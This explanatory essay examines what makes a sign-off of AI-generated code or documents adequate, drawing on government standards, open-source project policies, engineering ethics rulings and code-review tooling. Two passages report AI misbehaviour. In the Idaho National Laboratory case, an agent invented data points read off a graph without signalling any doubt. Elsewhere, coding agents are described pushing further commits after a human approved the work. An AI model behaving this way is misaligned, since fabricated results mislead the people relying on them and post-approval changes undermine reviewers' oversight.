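# Signing off AI output before production: what makes an attestation adequate and how gaps occur

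## What does it mean to sign off AI output?

Signing off AI output means stating on the record, before the output takes effect, that it meets certain requirements and may go ahead. The output may be computer code, a legal brief, a consultant's report or a message to a patient. Organisations want this statement partly because AI systems make mistakes that look much like correct work, so somebody has to check. A person also has to answer for any mistake that gets through, because a program cannot.

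Manufacturers have long signed declarations that a product meets a safety standard, and software teams had rules for approving each other's code well before AI wrote much of it. With AI, there is much more to check, and the signer may be the first person to read the work.

When people say "I signed it off", they can mean at least four things. A *review* is an examination of the work. An *approval* is the act, often a click in a tool, that lets the work proceed. An *attestation* is a recorded statement by an identified party that a specific piece of work meets stated requirements. A *sign-off* is an attestation that also permits the work to go into *production*, the point at which it takes effect outside the team that made it. The *signer* is the person or system in whose name the sign-off is made.

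### One small change to a website

The clearest examples come from software, and following them requires knowing how developers change code. A website's code is a collection of text files called the codebase. In a careful team, nobody edits the live files. A developer edits a copy, saves the edit as a *commit* with a short message describing it, and opens a *pull request*, which is a proposal to add the commit to the team's shared code. On the pull request's web page, colleagues can see exactly which lines would change, comment on them and approve the proposal. Somebody then merges the commit into the shared code, and the team eventually copies that code to the servers the public uses. The code is then in production, as a legal brief is when it is filed.

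Each saved state of the code is a *revision*, and the tools identify it by a hash, a long string of characters computed from the contents. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so a person who claims to have checked a particular revision has identified the exact version.

A *coding agent* is an AI system that does the developer's part of this over many steps, with little direction. Guidance from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, in May 2026 describes a team giving an AI assistant a specification and letting it "code on its own". According to the guidance, some of the department's engineers also have GitHub Copilot, a commercial AI assistant, review code and report to a supervising engineer, and product teams use AI to summarise pull requests. So an AI may have written the change, its summary and the first comments on it before a person looks at it.

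Suppose a government web form has a box for an email address, and the box accepts anything at all. A coding agent writes a few lines that reject entries with no @ sign and opens a pull request. (The commit message could be "Add input validation for email field", which is the sample message in the Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for the department's engineers.)

A colleague reads the new lines, tries a dozen addresses and discovers that the code wrongly rejects any address containing a plus sign, but writes nothing down. The colleague has reviewed the code well but has not approved it or attested to anything. Another colleague sees that the same pull request is short and clicks "Approve" without reading it. That is an approval without a review, and arguably without an attestation, because clicking does not amount to a claim that the code meets any particular requirement unless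 the team has agreed on what a click means.

An attestation can also exist without the change being approved or tested. A tester who has no authority to release changes might write, "I tested this revision against our rules for email addresses and it meets them." The change still needs someone else's approval, and the tester could have written that sentence without running any tests.

A sign-off is an attestation, but it can easily be given without a review. For example, the manager of a service reads the AI's summary of the pull request, writes "meets the specification, fine to go live", and the code goes live. This case is the most worrying because the record looks the same as it would if the manager had spent an hour on the code.

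Developers also "sign" commits in a different sense. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00009 Signing code commits* requires every author to attach a cryptographic signature, made with a private key on the author's own machine, so that anyone can later verify who committed the change. Without this, a developer could enter somebody else's name as the author. The signature is good evidence of who made a change, but it doesn't show that anyone else read it. Confusingly, some projects also use "signed off" as a formal line in the commit message. The Linux kernel is one of them, and it accepts that line only from humans.

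### The definition from conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is an established field concerned with showing that things meet requirements. Its vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two bodies that write international technical standards. Their standard 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines attestation as the "issue of a statement, based on a decision", that someone has demonstrated the "fulfilment of specified requirements". The definition is also used in computing, where the *Attestation* entry in the documentation of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, repeats it word for word.

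The ISO/IEC definition requires an attestation to be "based on a decision", meaning a conclusion drawn from the results of a review. That conclusion may be negative. The older wording, still in Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) entry, was "a decision following review". The 2020 edition dropped "following review", but the requirement remains because a decision already presupposes a review. On this reading, the tester who ran no tests has not produced a proper attestation. The looser definition given earlier, which counts any recorded statement of the right kind, is more convenient for discussing bad attestations.

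"Review" also has a narrower meaning in the ISO/IEC standard than it has among programmers. In the standard, review comes after testing or inspection and means considering whether that work was suitable and adequate and what its results show. For the email box, trying a dozen addresses is testing, while asking whether a dozen was enough and whether anyone tried one with a plus sign is review. A programmer's "code review" covers both, and so does "review" as defined above. Someone who signs off based on an automated test report has reviewed the testing in the narrower sense only if they asked what the tests left out.

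NIST, the US standards agency, turned the whole sequence into four plain questions for a set of slides: How should it perform? How do we know it performs? Who says so? What about next week? The last question is about surveillance, the field's word for continued checking, which matters a good deal for code that changes daily.

The definition of an attestation gives a reader three things to look for: the object, meaning the exact work; the requirements; and the evidence for the decision. It doesn't mention a signer or a date. Those come from the rules for a *declaration*, which is an attestation by the party that supplies the object. ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004), requires a declaration to contain enough information for the recipient to identify the issuer, the object and the standards it refers to. The issuer must base it on the results of an appropriate assessment, such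 as testing or inspection. The ISO/IEC guide that 17050-1 replaced (1996) had a blunter list of minimum contents, which included the date and place of issue and the signature, name and function of the authorised person.

A sign-off therefore has five parts: the signer, the exact work, the requirements, the evidence and the date. For the email change, a developer could cover all five in two sentences: "On 14 April I, [name], checked revision 9c41e7 against the team's rules for email addresses and the department's developer testing standard. I ran 24 addresses, including ones with plus signs; results attached." Some teams have their tools issue the same information as structured data that another program can verify.

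Most sign-offs of AI output are declarations in this sense, because the organisation that used the AI is also the one vouching for the result. ISO/IEC class checking by an outside consultant as first-party too if the organisation controls the consultant. They also warn, in a note to the definition of attestation, that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". An honest, well-supported attestation can still turn out to be wrong, and the legal consequences then depend on law and contract.

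### The Home Office standard and its compliance form

The Home Office's SEGAS-00020, last updated on 20 March 2026, is a useful test of these ideas because it is short, public and directly about AI-written code. The first of its ten requirements is that a human must review and approve AI-assisted outputs before they reach production, and the explanation underneath narrows "a human" to "suitably qualified and experienced people". The Home Office expect this to happen usually through code review and testing, but give no criteria for who is suitably qualified. They make the team fully accountable for the code and specify that "team" means the human team, with AI systems counting as tools.

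The second requirement is traceability. Teams must mark AI-assisted changes and make them visible and auditable, and they should be able to show how people reviewed, validated and approved them. In the Home Office's example, the commit message about the email field ends with the tag "AI-assisted", and the pull request description includes a note that an AI tool helped to generate parts of the change, which "have been reviewed and amended by the author".

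The sample is a weak attestation. The tag records only provenance, or how the work came to exist. The sentence in the pull request claims that a review took place, but the reviewer is the author of the change, and it doesn't specify what the author checked the code against or how. It also doesn't identify which "parts of this change" it refers to. The standard's own web page has a similar gap. Its notice, "Developed with assistance from Copilot", discloses that an AI was involved but names no reviewer. Somebody presumably approved the standard, because the Home Office's *About* page states that engineering leadership must approve new standards before they join the site, but the notice doesn't mention any approval.

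SEGAS-00020 does not require an attestation. A team satisfies its first requirement if a qualified person reads the change and clicks "Approve". Code-hosting tools such as GitHub then store three of the five parts of an attestation, namely who clicked, when, and on which revision. The other two, the requirements and the evidence, are missing unless the reviewer writes them down.

The Home Office has also drafted a form for checking compliance, the *SEGAS-00020* page on a site called SEGAS Compliance. The page is on a development site, so any version in real use may differ. The form turns each of the ten requirements into a question that starts "Does this codebase pass the following requirement", which can be answered yes, no or N/A. It has no field for a name, revision, date or evidence. The page ends in a "Continue" button, and a later page or a login could supply some of these, most easily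 the name and date.

Even with a name and date, the answer would not work as a sign-off, because the question is about the whole codebase, whereas people review individual changes. Say a team has merged 200 AI-assisted changes since March and a colleague properly reviewed 199 of them. The team might reasonably answer "yes", meaning that it has a review rule and nearly always follows it. ISO/IEC has a stricter rule for declarations about groups of products. The declaration must cover each individual product and, where deliveries continue over time, each one as delivered. By that rule, a single "yes" covers all 200 changes, including the one that wasn't properly reviewed, and the team must recheck the answer as soon as change 201 goes live. "N/A" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the team uses no AI or that none of the AI's code has reached production yet.

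The same format works well for other standards. One question on the Home Office's *SEGAS-00004* form, which covers open-source licensing, is whether the codebase contains a licence file. Anyone can check that by looking at the codebase, whereas whether qualified people reviewed every AI-assisted change depends on a long series of past events.

The form looks like part of the "self-assurance mechanism" in the Home Office roadmap, which lets teams easily assert compliance. It may be quite useful as a survey of which teams believe they follow the standard, but it would be a mistake to treat a "yes" on it as the sign-off for any particular change. It would also be unfair to criticise the form for not providing that sign-off, since it wasn't meant to.

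The Ministry of Justice's *Engineering AI Governance Framework*, last reviewed in December 2025, separates permission to use an AI tool, such as a coding agent, from acceptance of what the tool produces. A body called the Technical Design Authority must sign off a project involving a new AI system or tool before launch, and the people who use AI tools must carefully review the outputs for accuracy.

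By contrast, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describe a form with nearly all the right fields. It applied to companies selling software to the federal government. Under the rules at the time, an agency could use software within the form's scope only after its producer had attested to certain secure development practices. The signer had to be the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company, and had to give a name, title and date. The company listed the products and versions covered, or declared that the attestation was company-wide. A wilfully false statement could be a crime. CISA estimated that each response would take three hours and 20 minutes.

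| Part | Home Office sample pull-request text | Home Office compliance form | CISA form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The author of the change | No field | Chief executive or designee, with title |
| Exact work | One pull request | The whole codebase, no revision | Company, products or versions |
| Requirements | None | Ten, one per question | A list of development practices |
| Evidence | A bare claim of review | No field | Room for attachments |
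| Date | Stored by the tool | No field | Required |

Even a perfectly completed CISA form would not help with the email box either, because the form covered how a company works, not whether anyone had read a given piece of code. The signer attested, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company consistently used practices such as multi-factor authentication and vulnerability scanning. The attestation also applied to future versions of a named product until the company notified the agencies that its practices had changed.

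### Missing and inadequate attestations

An attestation is missing when no identified party has made any statement about the work. It is inadequate when a reader cannot rely on the statement, either because one of the five parts is absent or because nothing supports its claims. The colleague who found the plus-sign bug wrote nothing down, so that attestation is missing. A "yes" on the compliance form would be inadequate as the sign-off for the email change.

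Work that lacks an attestation may still be sound and thoroughly checked. A missing attestation is easy to detect, because a program can block the merge of any change that lacks a statement and a name. An inadequate one is harder to detect, because someone has to read the statement, compare the revision it names with the one running, and ask to see the test results. Blocking merges may also lead to more inadequate attestations, since people will tick a box if they can't proceed without it.

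CISA refused incomplete forms, but a producer that could not honestly attest could instead identify the practices it could not vouch for, document what it did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan with milestones. The agency that wanted to keep using the software then had to request an extension or a waiver. The attestation was still missing, but everyone involved knew it, and a particular agency had taken responsibility for going ahead without it.

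The "no" on the Home Office form could serve a similar purpose. In ISO/IEC terms it records a negative decision and so is not an attestation, but it is more useful than a "yes" from someone who has not looked at the output. An inadequate attestation is hardest to catch when the signer has filled in all five parts without opening the file. The statement itself doesn't reveal this, so an auditor has to look for evidence the review should have left, such as comments, test runs and the tool's logs.

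## Who is fit to sign for work an AI produced?

The Home Office leaves each team to decide who is qualified to approve AI-assisted work. Some open-source projects, engineering bodies, nuclear software developers and an academic conference have been more specific about whose name may go on AI-produced work. Their rules ask for four things. Authority is the right to make the statement and to commit whoever has to stand behind it. Competence is skill in the field. Independence means signers are not checking their own work. Understanding means the signer knows how this particular piece of work functions. The head of a government department, for example, has authority over the web form with the email box, but probably couldn't explain what the new lines of code do.

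### Authority

The Linux kernel is the central part of the Linux operating system. People who want to change it send in a *patch*, a file listing the lines to add and remove, and each patch carries a line that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. By adding that line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that many open-source projects share. One of them is QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer in software, and QEMU's *Code provenance* policy reproduces the certificate in full. The contributor certifies at least one of the first three clauses, and clause (d) in every case:

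- **(a)** The contributor created the work, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence named in the file.
- **(b)** The work builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and the contributor has the right under that licence to submit the modified version.
- **(c)** Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave the work directly to the contributor, who has not modified it.
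- **(d)** The contributor understands that the project is public and that it will keep a record of the contribution, including the sign-off, indefinitely.

Despite its name, "Signed-off-by" is mainly an attestation about legal rights. None of the clauses is about whether the code works, so a contributor could truthfully certify all of them for a patch that crashes the computer. QEMU's developers use other lines for quality, such as "Reviewed-by" from someone who has examined the patch and finds it acceptable, and "Tested-by" from someone who has run it. The "Signed-off-by" lines also record a chain of people, because the maintainer who accepts a patch into their part of QEMU must check the contributor's line and add their own.

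For AI-written code, the Linux kernel's developers have added duties that the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) doesn't contain. Under their *AI Coding Assistants* rules, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", since only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing requirements, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the contribution. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability for every patch as non-negotiable.

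The developers have found it harder to agree on how to record the AI's part. The rules published with Linux 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the exact model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line, arguing that not everyone complied, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected that the line was already useful as a signal to review the patch accordingly. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, proposed a compromise, "Assisted-by: LLM", which records that the contributor used a large language model but not which one. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches.

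The shorter wording was in a September copy of the rules, but by November 2026 the whole attribution section was gone. Contributors still have to disclose their tools under a separate document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, as Pinchart (2026) had pointed out in reply to Layton. The ban on AI agents adding "Signed-off-by" did not change.

QEMU's developers read the same certificate differently. They agree that a human has to sign, but doubt that a human honestly can. According to the 2025 patch that proposed their ban on AI-generated code, it is "not considered credible" to claim compliance with clause (b) or (c) for such code. Clause (c) requires another person to have certified the work, and an AI tool is not a person. Clause (b) requires earlier work with a suitable licence, but AI companies train their models on material under many licences, some incompatible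 with QEMU's. The policy doesn't discuss clause (a), but someone who relied on it would still have to claim the right to submit the code.

QEMU's developers are arguably stricter than the certificate. They expect a contributor to "fully understand the copyright and license status" of the code, while clause (b) requires contributors to vouch for the earlier work's licence only to the best of their knowledge. But the certificate's claim that the contributor has the right to submit the code has no such qualification, and the kernel's rules give no method for discovering that an AI has reproduced somebody else's code. QEMU's developers seem to have the better reading of the certificate. The kernel's developers are assuming that the problem will rarely arise, and so far that looks reasonable.

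The ban was still in a copy of QEMU's policy stored in July 2026, although Bonzini (2026) had proposed in May to relax it, in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*. Bonzini argued that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal would allow AI-generated tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which are fairly easy to remove if a copyright problem turns up. Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

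Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last part. Maintainers can reasonably volunteer for extra reviewing, because the time is theirs. But if the limit exists because the whole project might have to rip out tainted code, Maydell asked, shouldn't the project decide rather than one maintainer? Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to judge that a piece of code was too specific to QEMU to be an accidental copy. That may be true, but Maydell was asking who has the authority to accept the risk, not whether a maintainer is competent to judge it. Companies have the same problem when a team leader accepts a risk that would fall on the whole firm.

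GCC's *AI Policy*, which covers a widely used set of compilers, takes a middle course. The project declines "legally significant" contributions containing AI-generated content, with an exception for test cases. Only a human may certify the DCO, and a human must also decide whether to include the contribution.

### Competence

Nobody has to be a good programmer to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), but engineers may not seal plans unless they are competent to have produced them. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on a set of plans, and under North Carolina's rules may do so only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies this to AI in its 2025 *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Licensees must control the data that goes into the AI, examine the work both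 in progress and at the end, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They should not use AI on a project where they don't already have established competence.

The board also requires the licensee to be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program, though not to actually redo the work. The same test would be useful for software. Most web developers could write the check on the email box by hand, but far fewer could write a 3,000-line change in a language they rarely use, even if they could follow it well enough to click "Approve".

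A competent person can still be unfit to sign, as a case from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) shows. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* describes an experienced environmental engineer, Engineer A, whose client wants a report on a contaminant and a set of plans for groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A has an AI write the first draft of the report, then checks the key facts against journal articles and searches for copied phrases. For the plans, Engineer A uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool, gives the result a cursory review and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

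The board saw no lack of competence in Engineer A and did not object to how the report was checked, though it criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's confidential information and leaving out technical citations. It concluded that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the plans without having maintained responsible charge over them.

NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion" and explicitly excludes reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them. Taken literally, this would disqualify most people who approve a coding agent's work, because they first see the code when the agent has finished. The board applied the definition less literally, accepting that the report was under Engineer A's "direction and control" even though Engineer A received it from the AI as a finished draft, after a few refining prompts. The main difference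 between the report and the plans was how thoroughly Engineer A checked them.

They described what they would have liked to see and compared it to supervising an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges what comes back, and accepts it only after understanding it. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) describe working in much this way at Idaho National Laboratory in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*. They were adding test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. Before a coding agent wrote anything, the developer had it read the relevant experimental paper, explain which physical mechanisms were probably at work, and propose a plan.

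Bhave and colleagues report a result that is in some tension with the North Carolina guidelines. Using the agent, a developer with "limited prior familiarity" with the physical model finished a test case in about six hours. A comparable case had once taken an experienced contributor four to five days. Bhave and colleagues warn that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it does show why organisations will be tempted to let people work slightly outside their field, where an agent makes it easy to produce something plausible. The developer may well have met North Carolina's standard, since limited familiarity with one model isn't the same as incompetence in the field. The guidelines give no precise point at which a gap in knowledge becomes too large.

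### Independence

Someone who has directed an agent closely knows the work well but is badly placed to be its only checker. In the email example, suppose the developer who wrote the instructions forgot that addresses can contain plus signs. The agent follows the instructions, and the developer tries a dozen ordinary addresses and is satisfied. The code and the tests both miss plus signs because the developer forgot them, and a colleague would have been more likely to notice.

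*Two-party review* requires two different trusted people to agree to a change before it is accepted. The rule was simple to apply when one person wrote the code and a colleague approved it. When an agent writes the code, a team could treat the AI as the author and the person who instructed it as the reviewer. The form would then list an author and a reviewer, even though only one person had thought about the change.

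GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent, but only in repositories that require approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't count their own approval toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve the change before anyone can merge it.

Bhave and colleagues reach the same conclusion by applying a nuclear standard. The TMAP8 software follows NQA-1, a set of quality requirements for the nuclear industry, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the software. When an agent writes code, Bhave and colleagues treat the human directing the work as the author, however much of it the AI produced. That person is responsible for the content and therefore can't verify it. Their quality plan also requires the independent reviewer to be human, which rules out a second AI agent, even one instructed to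 attack the first agent's work.

Their experience offers some support for this. In one test case, the agent left out a term describing how radiation damage in the material heals, so the program overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. The published paper the agent worked from had the same omission. Human review and extensive testing caught the error, which automated checks alone missed. In the other test case, an agent asked to read data points off a graph made some of them up without expressing any doubt.

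This is good evidence that people needed to check the work, but weaker evidence that the checker had to be someone other than the developer, because Bhave and colleagues don't say whether the developer or an independent reviewer spotted the missing term. They also used only two test cases, and newer models might not make the same mistakes. The argument about shared misunderstandings, as with the plus signs, seems to deserve more weight than the count of errors.

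Not everyone would call the person giving instructions the author. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system. A developer approves the change without reading it closely, and a student then can't enrol. On Camargo's account, the model produced the faulty expression, and reviewing it did not make the developer its producer. Who should have caught the fault and who must get the student enrolled are separate questions that may have different answers.

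Camargo is probably right about who produced the code, but this is compatible with the nuclear rule. Bhave and colleagues use "author" to mean a role with duties, and they need a human in that role so that the verifier has someone to be independent of. People may be willing to take on the role. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as the AI contributed more of it, but their willingness to accept accountability stayed fairly stable. Camargo notes, however, that the experiment doesn't show how people attribute code after a failure.

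Independence conflicts with responsible charge. NSPE wants the signer involved from the beginning, while the nuclear standard calls for a verifier who didn't originate the work. One person can't fully satisfy both. The practical answer is for one person to sign for how they directed the work and another to sign for having checked it. QEMU's "Signed-off-by" and "Reviewed-by" lines already allow for this.

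### Understanding

A signer who is authorised, skilled and independent may still not understand the change they are signing for. Under the Linux kernel guidelines, contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. A maintainer who has doubts may ask the submitter to explain the code in more detail, and may reject a patch without a detailed review if the submitter can't defend it.

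The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, have turned this expectation into a compulsory exercise. *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 conference, gives their reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, and the authors need not understand the problem or know why anyone cares about it. The committee worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions, and about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

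STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI to prepare their papers if they disclose any substantive use, but it requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission. Submissions are no longer anonymous, partly because the committee thinks authors "should be willing to stand behind their work". Nobody may be listed as an author on more than five submissions.

Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set a length of around 20 to 30 minutes and require a listed author to present and be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing but may not give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor,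 without considering its technical merits.

The recorded talk is an unusually direct test of understanding, and it should deter people who can't explain their paper at all. But only one author has to appear, so a paper with five authors can pass while four of them understand very little. A determined presenter could also rehearse a script that an AI wrote. The committee originally worried about authors who can't answer questions, but viewers can't question a recording. Some people who understand their work well also give bad talks. The conference will not notify authors of its decisions until February 2027, and the committee describes the policies as experiments.

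A kernel maintainer's follow-up question takes less effort than a video and has the advantage that the submitter can't prepare for it. Software teams could ask similar questions instead of requiring a video for every pull request. Before accepting a sign-off on the email check, a colleague might ask which valid addresses the new code would reject. Someone who understands the change can answer in a sentence, or will at least know how to find out.

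An explanation doesn't prove that the work is correct. The STOC committee recogn
ises this by requiring every proof to be complete in the paper and not allowing the video to correct an error. Engineer A could probably have given a fluent talk about groundwater infrastructure without noticing the missing safety features. The signer has to explain the particular plans being signed, including what is missing from them.

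### When senior signers are scarce

Organisations often respond to risky AI output by asking for a more senior signature, as in the disputed rule at Amazon. Critics object that experienced people are few and busy, and that many no longer work closely with the code, so they would either delay the work or sign without reviewing it.

The kernel's guidelines describe reviewers' time as a "scarce resource", and Bonzini argues that AI makes patches easier to write but no easier to understand. If anything, reviewing gets harder, because the reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter has thought through every line. Bhave and colleagues also found that the burden of review grows with the volume of output.

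By their rough timings, a TMAP8 test case used to take five days to write and now takes six hours. If an independent reviewer needs four hours to check a case properly (an assumption, not their figure), one full-time reviewer could previously keep up with ten developers but can now keep up with only one and a half.

However, seniority is not one of the four requirements. A mid-level colleague who works on the web form every week is likely to understand the email change better than the head of engineering, and can be just as independent. The colleague may lack authority, but an organisation can delegate it. CISA's form, for instance, accepted a designated employee in place of the chief executive. STOC's rules don't require the most eminent author to appear in the video, either. The objection is therefore strong against requiring a senior signature on every AI-assisted change, but much weaker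 against requiring a fit signer for every change.

Another response is to limit the amount of work that needs signing. STOC's cap of five papers and Bonzini's 20-line limit on bug fixes both do this, and kernel maintainers may give AI-generated patches a lower priority than human ones. These limits give up some of the speed that made the AI attractive. The alternative is to keep the speed and let reviews get shallower, which is roughly what Engineer A did after losing a mentor. The ethics board acknowledged that loss but still found that sealing the plans was unethical. If nobody fit to sign is available, the work has to wait, or someone with the authority has to let it through openly as unsigned.

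For some changes, a senior engineer's knowledge is irreplaceable, usually because few other people know how the systems fit together. Even then, the end of the process may be the wrong time to use it. An hour setting constraints before the agent starts would be closer to NSPE's idea of responsible charge than an hour skimming the finished code. For the email box, the senior engineer could specify which kinds of address the form has to accept, including those with plus signs. A developer would then instruct the agent, and a colleague who had done neither would test the result and sign.

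## What should a sign-off cover?

A colleague who is fit to sign for the email check can still leave it unclear whether the signature covers the Welsh version of the form, or people who registered years ago with unusual addresses and now want to log in. If the signer doesn't specify, the service manager will probably assume that it covers both, and the signer may later insist that it didn't.

To prevent this, a signer should settle six things:

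- the version of the work, down to the exact revision
- the properties the signer checked, such as function, security, dependencies, licensing and data handling
- the setting in which the work may run
- the actions the AI may still take
- anything important that the signer did not check
- the date or event that ends the sign-off

Every attestation needs the "exact work" and the "requirements", which here are the version and the properties. The other items limit the claim. They matter more with AI output because an agent can keep changing the work after the signer has finished.

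### The version and the setting

The most detailed rules about versions come from SLSA, a specification for protecting software against tampering between developers and users. Version 1.2 of its *Source* requirements sets three conditions for two-party review at the strictest level. Approval must apply to the final revision, so any changes made during the review must be reviewed too. An approval holds for only one context, such as one branch (a separate line of development) of one repository, and moving reviewed code elsewhere requires another review, except in well-understood automatic merges. Finally, the tool must clearly show reviewers what accepting the change will do.

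SLSA illustrates each condition with an attack. In one, the attacker sends a harmless change, waits for a colleague to approve it and then swaps in bad code. In another, the attacker copies the project, has an accomplice approve a change in the copy, and offers the change to the original project, where nobody trusts the accomplice. In the third, the attacker hides a malicious message in an image, knowing that the review tool displays only the file's raw data.

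A coding agent can cause the first problem without malice. It may keep pushing commits in response to failing tests or comments, even after a reviewer has approved the pull request. Reading only an AI's summary of the pull request defeats the purpose of the third condition, because the summary may differ from what the change does.

Taken literally, the first condition is hard to meet in a busy project because the shared code keeps changing. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, a reviewer has about one minute before the comparison on the screen is out of date. SLSA therefore lets teams collect approved changes on a buffer branch and merge them together. Nobody has reviewed the exact merged revision, so the tool must attest that it consists of exactly the approved changes, applied in order. This protects the reviewers' decisions, but changes that work separately can still fail together, so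 somebody has to test the combination.

SLSA's "context" covers where the code is stored, but a signer also needs to state where it will run. The email check might work on a new registration form but, on a login page, lock out existing users whose addresses break the new rule. Linux kernel developers expect this kind of precision from people who report security bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* rules out "latest mainline" as a version because it refers to different code from one week to the next. The documentation also requires reporters to mention any configuration, permissions or timing on which the bug depends.

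### When an approval stops counting

GitHub can enforce the first condition automatically if a team turns on the setting described in *About protected branches*. GitHub then records the exact set of changed lines when someone approves the work. If that set later changes, GitHub dismisses the approval as stale and blocks the merge until someone approves the work again. A new commit can trigger this, and so can merging a related pull request into the shared code.

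GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced a fix for a related gap. Previously, GitHub could combine approvals from several pull requests if they pointed to the same commit, so a change could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals. Each approval now counts only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* advises teams to turn on the setting that dismisses an approval when new code is pushed. Without it, the approval stands even if a developer then pushes code that differs from what the reviewer approved. Reviewers can withdraw an approval by hand if the pull request has changed significantly, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* suggests, but they have to notice the change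 first.

A milder option keeps old approvals valid as long as someone other than the last person to push approves the latest version. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers. It recommends dismissing stale approvals for anyone worried that unapproved content could slip into an approved pull request.

Kernel developers work by email and rely on judgement. Under the Linux kernel's *Submitting patches*, an author who sends a new version of a patch should keep its "Reviewed-by" and "Tested-by" lines unless the patch "has changed substantially", in which case the author should remove them and usually mention the removal. Reviewers then don't have to approve a patch again when only a comment was corrected. But the author decides what counts as substantial, and an author who has barely read an agent's latest commit can't judge that. For agent-written changes,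 the mechanical rule seems worth the extra clicks.

Neither approach helps after the merge. Another team could break the email check by changing the database behind it, with no new commit to the form and no pull request left to cancel. A written sign-off therefore needs to state when it expires, such as on a set date or after a named event.

### The properties and the AI's actions

SLSA is much less specific about what reviewers should look for. It recommends that they cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code and leaves the rest to the organisation.

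The Linux kernel documentation defines its terms more fully. A reviewer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line states that they carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the submitter and were satisfied with the response. The reviewer also believes that the patch is worthwhile and has no known issues that argue against including it, but expressly does not guarantee that it will achieve its purpose or "function properly in any given situation". "Tested-by" means only that the patch worked for the named person "in some environment", so neither line shows whether the patch works on a particular machine.

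Without instructions on what to check, reviewers notice some properties more than others. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests. It reports that reviewers frequently raised documentation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), style, testing and security, as well as whether the code worked.

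That summary leaves out dependencies, licensing and data handling, which are easy to miss when reading code line by line. A dependency is outside code that a program relies on, and a single new line in a list of packages can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read. Copied code looks the same whatever its licence. A line that logs rejected entries for debugging may look thoughtful but store people's email addresses. An organisation that cares about these things should ask for them explicitly.

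One person doesn't have to check every aspect of a change. In the Linux kernel, when a patch affects several subsystems, an "Acked-by" line from one maintainer usually covers only that maintainer's part. A security specialist could likewise sign only for a change's dependencies, as long as the record makes that limit clear.

Whether a sign-off should cover the AI's permitted actions is more contentious. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), professional developers designed a tool for reviewing agents' changes. One of the ideas was a "security cage", which restricts what the agent may do in the reviewer's workspace and displays the restrictions. In a follow-up survey, several respondents found its purpose unclear or thought it redundant, since teams usually restrict an agent when they configure it. They are probably right that the limits should be set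 there. But the signer still needs to know them, because an agent that can push to the branch after the approval can make changes that invalidate it.

### What the signer did not check

The Linux kernel developers' rules for AI assistants include a procedure for finding and fixing bugs. The assistant first reads the full process documentation and notes the commit ID of the code. Unless the bug is trivial, it must then try to create a reproducer, a program or series of steps that makes the bug happen. If the bug then does not seem real, the assistant stops.

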